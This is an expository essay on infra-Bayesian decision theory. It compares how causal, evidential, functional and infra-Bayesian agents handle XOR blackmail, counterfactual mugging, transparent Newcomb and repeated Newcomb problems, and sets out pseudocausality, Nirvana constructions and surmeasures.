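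Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay. They know that the coin has landed heads, so they can't get the $10,000, and paying would neither cause a gain nor be evidence of one. The bribe problem has the same structure, with a small sacrifice when the coin lands one way earning a large reward when it lands the other.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gets both problems right by treating a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent chooses the output that would have the best results, given that a predictor's model of the agent computes the same function. An infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choices in these problems.

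| Theory | Newcomb's problem | XOR blackmail | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Evidential | One box | Pay | Refuse |
| Functional | One box | Refuse | Pay |
| Infra-Bayesian | One box | Refuse | Pay |

Gelb describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory that is definite enough to run as a program. Functional decision theory requires an agent to work out what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output, and Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed. An infra-Bayesian agent instead considers a set of possible predictions and lets Murphy choose among them. The entries for the two new problems in the infra-Bayesian row are calculations, which none of these sources has tested in a working agent. Aryal and colleagues ran their program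 only on single-step problems and left planning over several steps to later work.

### Probability that disappears

Gelb models both problems with a variant of the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard reinforcement learning model in which a hidden state changes in response to the agent's actions and determines what the agent observes. Here the hidden state consists of the policy that the predictor expects and the observations so far. Murphy chooses the predicted policy at the start. As long as the agent's actions agree with that policy, the rules of the problem give the probabilities of what comes next. If an action disagrees, there is no next state, and the probability of that course of events is left out of the calculation. Gelb interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction.

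The remaining probabilities may add up to less than 1, so Gelb replaces distributions with *contributions*, which give outcomes weights that add up to at most 1. She replaces the credal set with a *supracontribution*, a closed, convex set of contributions that also contains every contribution formed by lowering a member's weights. Losses are never negative, so lowering a weight can't raise the expected loss, and adding these contributions doesn't affect the worst case.

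The table shows the expected loss for each combination of the agent's policy and the predicted one. Since these are losses, Murphy picks the highest number in each row.

| Problem | Agent's policy | Predicted: pay | Predicted: refuse | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | Pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
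| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Suppose the agent would pay the blackmailer but Murphy chooses the prediction that it would refuse. With probability 0.99, the house has no termites, no letter comes and the loss is 0. With probability 0.01, the house has termites and the letter comes. The agent then pays, which contradicts the prediction, so this 0.01 of probability is removed and the $1 million of damage doesn't count toward the expected loss. The expected loss is therefore 0, and Murphy does better by predicting correctly.

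An agent that refuses to pay has an expected loss of 0.01 whichever prediction Murphy makes. If he predicts payment, the letter comes with probability 0.99, but the agent's refusal removes that whole branch and leaves the 1% chance of termites without a letter. If he predicts refusal, there is still a 1% chance of termites, but they come with a letter.

The word "fuzzy" in Gelb's term *fuzzy supra-POMDP* means that a distribution can belong to a supracontribution to a degree. The degree is the largest factor by which one can multiply the distribution and still have a member of the set. For the agent that pays the blackmailer, the outcome "no letter and no termites" has weight at most 0.99, so the distribution that makes this outcome certain belongs to the set to degree 0.99.

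Missing probability plays the part of Nirvana because it adds nothing to the expected loss, just as if the agent had reached the best possible outcome. To convert the calculation to rewards, let each reward be 1 minus the loss L. If a contribution m has a total weight of w, its value is

1 − m(L) = m(1 − L) + (1 − w).

The right-hand side is the value of an a-measure with measure m and guaranteed value b = 1 − w. The probability lost to contradictions becomes guaranteed reward, so Gelb's model corresponds to the version of Nirvana with value 1, not the version with infinite value.

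The added term is essential when the agent maximizes rewards. Without it, missing probability would count as a reward of 0, and Murphy would try to cause contradictions. In counterfactual mugging, he could predict that a paying agent would refuse. The heads branch would then contribute nothing and the tails branch would contribute 0.5 × 0.0099, so paying would have a value of about 0.005. Refusing would have a value of about 0.0099, so the agent would refuse.

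As in the rare-offer version of the bribe problem, a Nirvana worth 1 is too weak when a false prediction is unlikely to be exposed. If the coin landed heads only 10% of the time, paying would have a true expected loss of 0.1, but Murphy could raise it to about 0.891 (0.9 × 0.990) by predicting refusal. The agent would still pay, since refusing has a loss of 0.990, but it would greatly overestimate the loss from paying. Repeating the problem many times can prevent this, because it gives the agent more chances to contradict a false prediction.

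### Refusing with the letter in hand

The infra-Bayesian agent also keeps to its plan after reading the blackmailer's letter. For each possible prediction, its update retains the expected cost of the branch in which no letter arrives. If the blackmailer predicted payment, the letter had a probability of 0.99, and the branch without a letter contributes 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 in expected termite damage. If he predicted refusal, the letter had a probability of 0.01, and the branch without a letter contributes no cost.

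If the agent now pays, Murphy picks the prediction of payment, and the total cost is 0.99 × $1,000 + $10,000 = $10,990. If the agent refuses, the total is $10,000 under both predictions. These are the same costs as in the first table, so the agent refuses, even though it can infer from its refusal that its house has termites.

### The pseudocausality condition

Gelb's model starts from a set of predictions, but one can also write down directly what happens to each type of agent. Kosoy and Appel's *Condition P* tells when such a belief function is pseudocausal:

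for all π and π′, if (m, b) ∈ Θ(π) and supp(m) ⊆ F(π′), then (m, b) ∈ Θ(π′).

Here π and π′ are partial or complete policies, supp(m) is the set of histories to which m gives positive weight, and F(π′) is the set of Nirvana-free histories that π′ can produce. Under this condition, if an a-measure is possible for an agent that follows π, and π′ would have led to the same actions in every history in supp(m), then the a-measure must also be possible for an agent that follows π′. So what happens to the agent can't depend on what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising.

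In counterfactual mugging, each complete policy has one distribution.

| Policy | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Agent pays $100 | Agent receives $10,000 |
| Refuse | Agent refuses | Agent receives nothing |

The first row puts half of its weight on a history in which the agent pays. An agent that refuses can't produce that history, so Condition P doesn't require the first distribution to be possible for that agent. For the same reason, the second distribution doesn't have to be possible for an agent that pays. The condition is satisfied because each policy has a real chance of producing a history that the other can't.

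XOR blackmail also satisfies Condition P. A payer receives the letter and pays with probability 0.99, and a refuser receives it and refuses with probability 0.01. Each does something the other would never do, and any positive probability of this is enough.

Counterfactual mugging fails Condition C, the condition for causal hypotheses, because what the agent receives after tails depends on how it would respond to heads. The bribe problem fails it for the same reason.

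Condition P is therefore weaker than Condition C. Every Nirvana-free causal hypothesis satisfies P. If a policy changes only where the resulting histories have probability 0 in a given environment, the a-measure stays the same, because the environment's response depends only on the history and the latest action, and the agent never performs the changed actions. The argument also works when an environment contains Nirvana, as long as one records only the a-measures that give Nirvana no weight.

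A pseudocausal hypothesis is this kind of partial record. It includes only what the environments produce when the agent does not reach Nirvana. In counterfactual mugging, an environment built for agents that pay would send an agent that refuses to Nirvana after heads and give it $10,000 after tails. Because the record for refusers omits this result, the $10,000 after tails seems to depend on the policy, although the environment that pays it reacts only to actions.

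### Adding Nirvana and taking it away

Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 3.1 shows that one can always restore the missing results. If Θ is a pseudocausal hypothesis, adding Nirvana in a certain way produces a causal hypothesis, and removing every a-measure with positive weight on Nirvana then recovers exactly Θ. Conversely, removing those a-measures from any causal hypothesis leaves a pseudocausal one. The theorem applies to hypotheses specified for partial policies that stop after a finite time. A separate theorem shows that these hypotheses extend uniquely to complete policies.

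The method for adding Nirvana builds the new set for a policy π′ from the existing sets Θ(π), where π is any partial policy that π′ continues, including π′ itself. Some histories in an a-measure from Θ(π) may stop at a point where π′ specifies a further action. The method extends each of these histories by that action, followed immediately by Nirvana, and leaves the others unchanged. The new set for π′ is the closed convex hull of all the a-measures produced this way, across every such π.

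In counterfactual mugging, let π be the partial policy that leaves the response to heads open. One distribution in Θ(π), which comes from the policy of paying, gives probability 0.5 to a history that stops at heads and 0.5 to tails with $10,000. We can extend it to an agent that refuses by adding "refuses, then Nirvana" after heads, which is what would happen to a refuser that Omega had mistaken for a payer. This completes the environment built for payers, which now gives $10,000 after tails whatever the agent would have done after heads. Condition C holds, and by Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 1 the hypothesis corresponds to a set of environments.

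The construction also adds results that no environment in the original problem would give, such as a payer paying and still reaching Nirvana. Murphy ignores these additions because he never picks an a-measure with a chance of infinite reward. For the same reason, removing Nirvana from a causal hypothesis and adding it back may yield a hypothesis with more a-measures, but every policy keeps the same value. Kosoy and Appel say that the correspondence becomes exact in both directions when Nirvana is worth 1 forever.

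We can therefore delete Nirvana and work with the belief function alone without changing the agent's choices. Anyone who thinks a hypothesis should describe environments can put Nirvana back to obtain them. Appel's practical reason for putting it back is that environments are a more restricted kind of object than belief functions in general, so someone is more likely to find a usable algorithm for them.

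The choice between the two forms is partly a matter of taste, but the theorem also shows that an agent can refuse the blackmailer or pay the mugger without believing that its decision affects the past or a branch that never happened. In the causal form, every environment the agent considers is an ordinary one in which effects follow actions, and its policy matters only through Murphy's choice of environment, as in Newcomb's problem.

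### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Appel later described pseudocausal hypotheses without mentioning predictors. In this version, the hidden state of the world is a *destiny*, a complete sequence of actions and observations fixed in advance. Murphy chooses a distribution over destinies. At each step, if the agent takes the action its destiny contains, it receives the next observation in the sequence. If it takes a different action, it receives the best possible reward.

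Suppose Murphy wants the termite problem to go badly and chooses a payer's destinies, which are a 99% chance of "letter, payment, no termites" and a 1% chance of "no letter, termites". An agent that refuses to pay contradicts the destiny with the 99% chance, so it never pays the $1,000. In counterfactual mugging, paying on heads likewise rules out the distribution in which the agent refuses on heads and receives nothing on tails.

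Appel connects this with a slogan from discussions of functional decision theory, which is also the title of an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). The agent accepts a worse result in a bad situation to make that situation impossible or less likely. Refusing the blackmailer would be worse than paying him if it were fixed that there are no termites and that he will punish a refusal, but he doesn't create that situation. Soares and Fallenstein describe a problem that fits the slogan better, because refusing does hurt the agent in it.

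In their *counterfactual blackmail*, a researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost an AI trading system at least $150 million. Once he releases it, the system can stop it only by sending him $100 million within a day. The crash would hurt him too, so he releases the virus only if he is sure the system will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent would pay, since $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher therefore releases it against a causal agent, but not against an agent that would refuse to pay.

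With an infinite Nirvana, the payoffs in millions of dollars are as follows.

| Agent's policy | Predicted: pay | Predicted: refuse | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Refuse | ∞ | 0 | 0 |

The infra-Bayesian agent refuses. If it ever found the virus released, this policy would cost it an extra $50 million or more, but its refusal makes that situation impossible.

The belief function for this problem technically violates Condition P. An agent that refuses to pay is certain to see no virus. If there were no virus, an agent that pays would act exactly as the refusing agent does, so the condition requires "no virus" to be possible for the paying agent too. In the actual problem, the researcher always releases the virus against an agent that pays. Adding the missing outcome doesn't change the value of either policy, because Murphy chooses the worst outcome for the agent,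 and "no virus" would spare the paying agent a loss of $100 million.

Gelb's own definition of pseudocausality takes this into account by requiring only that no suboptimal policy differs from an optimal one solely in situations that have probability 0 under the suboptimal policy. Here the suboptimal policy is to pay, and under that policy the agent is certain to face the virus, where the two policies differ, so the problem passes her test. Whether a problem passes depends on its rewards, since they determine which policies are optimal, whereas Condition P has to hold whatever the rewards are. If the virus were a gift that the researcher gave only to agents that would pay him afterwards, Condition P would add the outcome where the agent loses the gift, and Murphy would use it.

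## Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor: acausal hypotheses

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent faces two boxes and can see into both. The small box holds $1. The large box holds $100 if Omega, a predictor that is never wrong, has predicted that the agent would take only the large box on seeing it full. Otherwise the large box is empty. The agent may take the large box alone ("one box") or both boxes.

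The agent sees what the large box holds before it chooses, so a policy must cover both cases. There are four policies.

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Box is full, agent takes it | $100 |
| One box | Both boxes | Box is full, agent takes it | $100 |
| Both boxes | One box | Box is empty, agent takes it | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Box is empty, agent takes both | $1 |

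A causal agent that saw a full box would take both boxes, since $101 is more than $100 and its choice can't empty the full one. An evidential agent would do the same if Omega had even a slight chance of error, because it can already see the money and its choice gives no further evidence about whether the money is there. Omega foresees this, so both agents find an empty box and leave with $1. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes only the full box and gets $100.

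Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss at length, has the same structure. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver who can predict his behaviour will take him to town only if he would pay her once they arrive. In town he no longer needs her and paying only costs him money, but only people who would pay reach the town.

### A false prediction that nobody can expose

The Nirvana construction, which solved Newcomb's original problem, gives these results for the transparent one, in dollars, with an infinite Nirvana.

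| Agent's policy | Predicted: one always | Predicted: one if full, both if empty | Predicted: both if full, one if empty | Predicted: both always | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One always | 100 | 100 | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| One if full, both if empty | 100 | 100 | ∞ | 1 | 1 |
| Both if full, one if empty | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| Both always | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the agent would take one box if the large box is full and both if it is empty. Murphy sets Omega's prediction to "both always", so Omega leaves the large box empty. The agent sees this and takes both boxes, as predicted. The prediction is wrong about what the agent would do if the large box were full, but the agent never sees a full box and so never contradicts it.

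This policy actually earns $100 but is now valued at $1. That ties it with always taking both boxes, which does earn $1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better policy. Always taking one box also earns $100 but ranks below both, because Murphy can write in "both if full, one if empty", which leaves the agent with only an empty box.

Gelb worked through the same problem with $1,000,000 and $1,000 and got the same tie. Of the problems she models, it is the only one in which the policies the agent rates best differ from those that are actually best. Her agent expects to find the box empty whatever policy it follows.

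Omega's perfect accuracy is not enough to produce the tie. The predictor in counterfactual mugging is also perfect, but the coin flip in that problem gives every false prediction a chance of being shown to be wrong.

### Where Condition P fails

The table of true outcomes is a belief function, with one distribution for each policy. Under Condition P, an outcome that is possible for one policy must also be possible for any other policy that would have acted the same way in that outcome.

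Under the policy "both always", the only possible outcome is that the box is empty and the agent takes both. This history is also consistent with the policy of taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty, so condition P requires the outcome to be possible under that policy too. But that policy's only outcome in the table is that the box is full and the agent takes the $100, so the condition fails.

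It also fails for the two policies that take only the predictor's box when that box is empty. An agent that would have taken both boxes if the predictor's box had been full can find it empty and take only that box, but an agent that always takes one box cannot.

Adding the two missing outcomes would satisfy Condition P but lower the values of the two good policies to $1 and $0, the same values the Nirvana construction gives them. The accurate belief function is therefore *acausal*, meaning that it meets the general conditions on hypotheses but not Condition P.

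### When an empty box is the test

Gelb also considers a version in which Omega leaves the large box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it *empty*. Omega's decision no longer depends on what the agent would do on seeing the box full.

| Policy | True outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One always | Box is full, agent takes it | $100 |
| One if full, both if empty | Box is empty, agent takes both | $1 |
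| Both if full, one if empty | Box is full, agent takes both | $101 |
| Both always | Box is empty, agent takes both | $1 |

The best policy is to take both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. Because the agent would turn down a dollar if the large box were empty, it never finds that box empty.

With acausal hypotheses, the Nirvana construction gives every policy its true value. If an agent takes only the one box even when it sees that the box is empty, Murphy can leave the box empty only by choosing a hard-coded policy that takes both boxes in that case. The agent then sees the empty box, takes only that box, and goes to Nirvana because its action contradicts the hard-coded policy.

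Some false predictions still go undetected in this version. If the agent always takes both boxes, Murphy could set the prediction to "both if full, one if empty". Omega would then fill the box, and the agent would take $101 without ever contradicting the prediction. Murphy would not choose this prediction because it benefits the agent. So this version also strictly violates Condition P, as counterfactual blackmail did, but adding the missing outcomes leaves every policy's value unchanged.

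Kosoy and Appel's test is whether a false prediction can keep the agent out of every situation where it would refute the prediction. For a given reward function, only false predictions that would hurt the agent matter. They relate this test to two kinds of sacrifice. An agent that refuses to pay to stop the virus makes a bad situation worse so that it won't arise, and any predictor that wrongly creates the situation will see the refusal. A hitchhiker who pays makes a good situation worse so that it can arise. If the driver wrongly predicts that he won't pay, she leaves him in the desert, where he can't show her that she was wrong.

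### A small chance of error

The lockout disappears if Omega sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the time, at random, the large box is empty when it should be full or full when it should be empty. In the original version, Omega looks at what the agent would do with a full box. Taking one box when the large box is full and both when it is empty then has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1 = $99.01. Always taking both has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2.

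If Murphy writes in "both always" against an agent that takes one box when the box is full, the box is full 1% of the time. When it is full, the agent takes one box and reaches Nirvana, so its expected reward is infinite. Murphy therefore has to predict the agent correctly, and the problem is now pseudocausal.

If the predictor is perfect, the policy of taking one box when the box is full and both when it is empty is worth only $1 under the Nirvana construction. Any positive error rate prevents this. At an error rate of one in ten thousand, the same policy is worth about $99.99, although an agent could not notice the difference between the two error rates in a lifetime of play.

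A finite Nirvana is less effective here, as it was when the bribe was rarely offered. In Gelb's noisy version, Omega's only error is to fill the box 1% of the time for agents that would take both. An outcome that contradicts the policy Murphy writes in counts as the best possible result, which here is $101. Murphy can write in "both always", which an agent that takes one box if full and both if empty contradicts only when the box is full. That agent's policy is then worth 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2 in a single round. Always taking both is also worth $2, so the two policies tie again.

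A second round breaks the tie. The false prediction goes undetected only if the box is empty both times, which has a probability of 0.9801. The agent's value rises to 0.9801 × $1 + 0.0199 × $101, or about $2.99 a round, while always taking both boxes is still worth $2. As the number of rounds grows, the share in which Murphy can mispredict shrinks, and the value approaches the true $100.

If Omega makes no mistakes, the agent can supply the randomness. Kosoy and Appel describe an agent that always knows which action it intends, but an exploration coin occasionally makes it do the opposite. Omega predicts the intention and also knows how the coin will land, so it reverses its usual treatment of the large box when the coin calls for exploration. The agent goes to Nirvana if its *intention* contradicts the prediction.

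Suppose Murphy writes in that the agent always intends to take both boxes, when it actually intends to take one box if Omega's box is full and both if it is empty. On most rounds the box is empty and nothing reveals the error. When the coin calls for exploration, Omega fills the box. The coin then makes the agent take both boxes, but the agent intended to take one. This contradicts the intention Murphy wrote in, so the agent goes to Nirvana.

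With a 1% chance of exploration, this agent's policy is worth $99, because when it explores it finds an empty box and takes only that box. Always intending to take both boxes is worth $1.99. So exploration costs about a dollar and restores the correct ranking, provided the agent has reliable access to its own intentions.

### Surmeasures

Kosoy and Appel also found a way to keep a perfect predictor without exploration. They begin with an Omega whose error rate is unknown but above zero and at most 1%, and ask what happens as the rate shrinks.

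The prediction "both always" is false for an agent that would take one box if it were full. Under this prediction, the agent has some chance of Nirvana at every positive error rate, so its expected reward is infinite. In the limit, where the error rate is zero, the box is certainly empty and the expected reward is $1. The sets in the theory must contain their limits, so Murphy can choose this one, even though he would avoid every environment in the sequence leading to it.

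The result depends on whether one discards every outcome distribution that includes Nirvana before or after taking the limit as the error rate shrinks. Discarding them first leaves only the accurate predictions, and their limit is "the box is full and the agent takes the $100", which is correct. But the resulting belief function still fails Condition P, so the theorem that recovers ordinary environments doesn't apply.

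Kosoy and Appel solve this by preventing Murphy from using a limit to get rid of a chance of Nirvana. A *surmeasure* is a measure together with a label, "possible" or "impossible", for every history that ends in Nirvana. Any such history with positive weight must be labelled "possible". One with weight 0 may also be labelled "possible", and its weight is then written 0⁺, an infinitesimal amount. Adding a guaranteed value b gives an *a-surmeasure*. Infinite reward with weight 0⁺ still counts as infinite, so Murphy avoids any a-surmeasure that labels a Nirvana history "possible".

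The distance between two a-surmeasures (m₁, b₁) and (m₂, b₂) is

max( d(m₁, m₂) + |b₁ − b₂|, γᵗ ),

where d is the ordinary distance between measures and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The exponent t is the length of the shortest Nirvana history that one of them marks as possible and the other as impossible. If they agree on all such histories, the second term is 0.

In the transparent problem, Nirvana is possible after the history "box full, agent takes one" at every positive error rate. The outcome in which the box is certainly empty and Nirvana is impossible therefore stays at least γᵗ away from all of these environments, however small the error rate gets, so it is no longer their limit. The new limit has a certainly empty box and a 0⁺ chance of Nirvana, and Murphy won't choose this limit.

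By Theorem 1 of the August 2020 post, adding all the limits that this notion of distance requires to the ordinary measures gives exactly the surmeasures, so they aren't an arbitrary addition to the theory. But they depend on the reward for Nirvana being infinite, because a finite reward with infinitesimal weight would contribute nothing.

A *survironment* is an environment that may give an otherwise impossible observation with probability 0⁺, after which the agent is sure to reach Nirvana eventually. A *surcausal hypothesis* is a causal hypothesis built from a-surmeasures, and corresponds to a set of weighted survironments. Theorem 3.2, the counterpart of the theorem on pseudocausal hypotheses, shows that adding Nirvana to an acausal hypothesis in the right way produces a surcausal hypothesis, and that removing Nirvana recovers the original exactly.

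The acausal method of adding Nirvana differs from the pseudocausal one only in its use of 0⁺. For example, a partial policy might take both boxes if the large one is empty and leave the response to a full box open. Under this policy, the box can be empty and the agent can take both. Extending the policy so that the agent takes only the large box if it is full adds the history "box full, agent takes one, Nirvana" to this outcome. The pseudocausal method gives that history weight 0, so it disappears and Murphy can still give the agent an empty box, whereas the acausal method gives it weight 0⁺, which makes the whole outcome useless to Murphy. The true outcome, in which the box is full, comes from the agent's complete policy and needs no extension, so it has no Nirvana history of weight 0⁺.

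Every hypothesis can therefore describe a set of environments even here, but I think the method has a rather serious drawback. The 0⁺ does not represent anything the designer believes about Omega, who is by assumption never wrong. It only serves to stop Murphy from choosing an outcome that the original belief function never included.

### In front of a full box

The alternative is to leave out Nirvana and use the acausal hypothesis directly, which for transparent Newcomb is the table of four policies and their outcomes. Murphy then has nothing to choose. A policy of taking one box when the box is full is worth $100, and a policy of taking both when it is full is worth at most $1.

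The agent holds to this even after it sees the $100. Suppose it planned to take both boxes if the large one was empty, and it now sees a full one. If it takes one box, its hypothesis puts all the weight on the history it is in, and the reward is $100. If it takes both, its complete policy is to take both boxes whatever it sees. Under that policy the hypothesis puts no weight on a full box, and all the value comes from the other branch, where the agent gets $1. The update keeps this dollar as a guaranteed value, so the agent values taking both boxes at $1, even though it sees $101 in them.

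Many people find this absurd. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* lists very counterintuitive results among the challenges to functional decision theory, citing the philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes that this reaction arises because decision theory shades into game theory whenever a predictor makes predictions about situations that may not arise. Advice that is sensible as a commitment then looks irrational to someone who considers only the branch where the agent has to honour it.

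This seems right for the hitchhiker, who would gladly sign a binding promise in the desert. But it doesn't show that he should pay if he made no promise and has already reached the town. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because its theory requires dynamic consistency, so the calculation won't persuade someone who rejects that requirement. The agent also risks giving up a dollar for nothing if its hypothesis is wrong and the $100 was there regardless of its policy.

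### Maximin over policy-dependent environments

Theorem 6 extends this treatment to almost any way in which the world might depend on a policy. Let S be a set of policy-dependent environments. For each policy π, collect the distributions π·e that it produces with the members of S, as a-measures with a guaranteed value of 0:

Θ₀(π) = {(π·e, 0) : e ∈ S}.

This collection can always be completed to an acausal hypothesis Θ, as long as very late changes of policy have only a slight effect on earlier events, with the same limit on that effect for every member of S. For every utility function U, the policies that maximise the worst-case value under Θ are exactly those that maximise

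inf over e ∈ S of E(U | π, e).

The infimum, written inf, is the minimum, or the value that the members of S approach if none of them attains it.

The proof is short because it relies mostly on other results. Kosoy and Appel first show that a collection of a-measures for each policy needs to meet only four conditions to become an acausal hypothesis. There must be at least one a-measure for every policy, and S supplies these. The weights and guaranteed values must have upper bounds, and here every weight is 1 and every guaranteed value is 0. The sets must change continuously with the policy, which follows from the restriction on late changes. Finally, it must be possible to set the scale so that the worst value is 0 and the best is 1, and probability distributions with no added value already meet this requirement.

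Completing the hypothesis then adds averages, limits and a-measures that Murphy never has reason to choose. An average of several distributions can't give a lower expected reward than all of them, and a limit can't give less than the infimum. So every policy keeps its value and rank. A separate result guarantees that a best policy exists.

If S has only one member, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected reward in that policy-dependent environment, as UDT recommends. The Nirvana construction with ordinary environments needs false predictions to have a chance of being exposed. That condition isn't needed here, because Murphy chooses among the members of S, and each member already specifies how its predictor responds to the agent's real policy.

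When S has several members, the agent follows a maximin version of UDT. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether Omega looks at what it would do with a full box or with an empty one, and S contains both versions of the transparent problem.

| Policy | Omega looks at the response to a full box | Omega looks at the response to an empty box | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always | $100 | $100 | $100 |
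| One if full, both if empty | $100 | $1 | $1 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $0 | $101 | $0 |
| Both always | $1 | $1 | $1 |

The agent always takes one box. It gives up a possible extra dollar but guarantees itself $100 under either rule. A Bayesian who assigned probabilities to the two rules would do the same unless more than 99% sure that Omega looked at the response to an empty box.

The theorem also covers problems in which a random device helps. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will go to and waits for it there. In one version, the agent can buy a coin toss that Death can't foresee. In the policy-dependent environment, the agent then has a 50% chance of survival if it buys the toss and no chance otherwise. It buys the toss if survival is worth more than twice the price.

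When Kosoy and Appel wrote, their framework did not cover the absent-minded driver, a well-known problem for UDT. The driver has to turn off at the second of two identical exits, but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. A policy in the framework takes the whole history as its input, and the driver doesn't remember his whole history.

### Where the dependence on the policy comes from

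In each of these problems, someone tells the agent how the world responds to its policy. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that this is a kind of cheating, because it assumes the agent already has the right hypothesis. Theorem 6 turns a set of policy-dependent environments into good decisions, but it doesn't provide a way to find the set.

This information removes some well-known difficulties, such as the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between $5 and $10 by searching for proofs about what would follow from each choice. If the agent is going to take the $5, the statement "the agent takes the $10" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, including that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. Demski and Garrabrant describe how such an agent can find a proof like this and take the $5 because of it. An infra-Bayesian agent takes the $10 because its belief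 function directly assigns $10 to that policy, so it doesn't have to reason about its own code.

Functional decision theory tries to derive what a belief function takes as given. In the formula proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what it has observed, and FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's decision procedure. The graph G shows how changing that output would affect everything else, including Omega's prediction. The *do* operator, borrowed from causal modelling, sets the output to a by intervention and computes the consequences.

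An agent's decision procedure has one actual output, just as 7 × 8 has one value. For every other a, evaluating the formula means working out what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a *counterpossible*, and Kocurek lists the lack of an account of counterpossibles among the theory's main challenges.

Jessica Taylor (jessicata, 2026) goes further in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, arguing that no such account is possible. She considers claims about what would follow if a program had halted, or returned some output, when in fact it did not. In a consistent mathematical theory that can prove the actual output of any program that halts, such as Peano arithmetic, assuming a different output contradicts a theorem, so every statement follows. Taylor thinks the counterfactuals that functional decision theory needs do not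 exist, so the theory is ill-defined and nobody can adequately formalise it.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments must include counterpossibles, and they examine two attempts to formalise them, one with graphical models and one with proof search. The post *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define the missing *do* operator, using Parfit's hitchhiker as an example. *Pragmatic FDT* instead sets counterpossibles aside and does not try to give an abstract definition of when two algorithms are the same.

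Taylor's argument does not show that infra-Bayesianism is ill-defined. She directs it at one formula and explicitly exempts UDT. A belief function is a mathematical function that has a value for every policy, including those the agent doesn't follow. The agent compares two policies by looking up their values. It never assumes that its own program returns something it doesn't return, so no contradiction can arise.

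But the argument raises the question of what makes a belief function *correct*. If the agent is a deterministic program, it follows only one policy, and the set assigned to that policy either contains the true distribution or doesn't. It is unclear what would make the sets assigned to other policies right or wrong, unless there are facts about what would have happened if the program had behaved differently.

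Ordinary environments share this difficulty with acausal hypotheses. They give results for actions that the agent never takes, and if the agent's code determines its actions, those results have impossible premises. A defender of functional decision theory has made this point about causal decision theory, arguing that physical counterfactuals are ultimately mathematical ones.

Reading a belief function as a rule about *kinds* of agents avoids impossible premises. "Omega fills the box for agents that would take one" then describes how Omega treats many different programs. Some of them take one box and some take both, so the rule can be true or false and we don't have to suppose that any program outputs something it doesn't. An agent could check the rule by watching Omega deal with others. It would still have to assume that Omega treats it like other agents with the same policy, which is plausible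 if Omega reads policies but doubtful if Omega decides by something else, such as the agent's manufacturer.

The same doubt arises with imperfect predictors. Suppose a program fills the box using a rough model of the agent, trained on its past behaviour. It is then unclear how much the prediction would change with the agent's policy. A designer has to answer that question to write down the belief function, just as a designer using functional decision theory has to draw the graph.

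Infra-Bayesianism at least allows the agent to be unsure of the answer. Suppose the agent gives prior weight v to the hypothesis that the large box is full whatever its policy, and 1 − v to Omega's original rule. Taking only the large box if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty, is worth $100 under either hypothesis. Always taking both is worth 101v + (1 − v) = 1 + 100v dollars, which is better only if v is above 0.99. The agent can therefore choose well with only a vague idea of how the world depends on its policy, because the $100 is so much larger than the dollar it gives up. If the small box held $90 instead, always taking both would be better whenever v was above 0.1, so the agent would need a much better idea of how the world depends on its policy.

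An agent that sticks to one policy may not get enough evidence to tell which hypothesis is true. If it always takes both boxes, it finds the large one empty every time, which fits both Omega's rule and the hypothesis that the large box is always empty. To distinguish the two, the agent would have to switch to a policy of taking only the large box when it is full, and then see whether the box fills. It can do this only if it meets Omega more than once.

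## Newcomb's problem repeated: how far ahead a predictor may look and what can be learned

Suppose the agent plays Newcomb's original problem over endless rounds, with $1,000 in the transparent box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in the opaque one. Kosoy and Appel consider two rules Omega might use. Under the 100-round rule, Omega fills the opaque box if the agent's policy is to take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, whatever the boxes turn out to hold. Under the endless rule, Omega fills it only if the policy is to take one box forever. Their theory allows the 100-round rule as a hypothesis but not the endless rule.

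### How much the distant future may matter

The condition that excludes the endless rule concerns policies that differ only at a late stage. The distance between two policies is γᵗ, where t is the first time at which they act differently and γ is between 0 and 1, so policies that agree for a long time are close together. Distances between histories work the same way. The *continuity condition* says that a small enough change of policy changes the set of possible outcomes only slightly. For every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that

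d(π, π′) < δ implies d(Θ(π), Θ(π′)) < ε.

The distance between the two sets is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest one may have to go from a point in either set to reach the other set. The condition leaves out a-measures that include Nirvana, or whose weights or guaranteed values are needlessly large, because Murphy never picks them.

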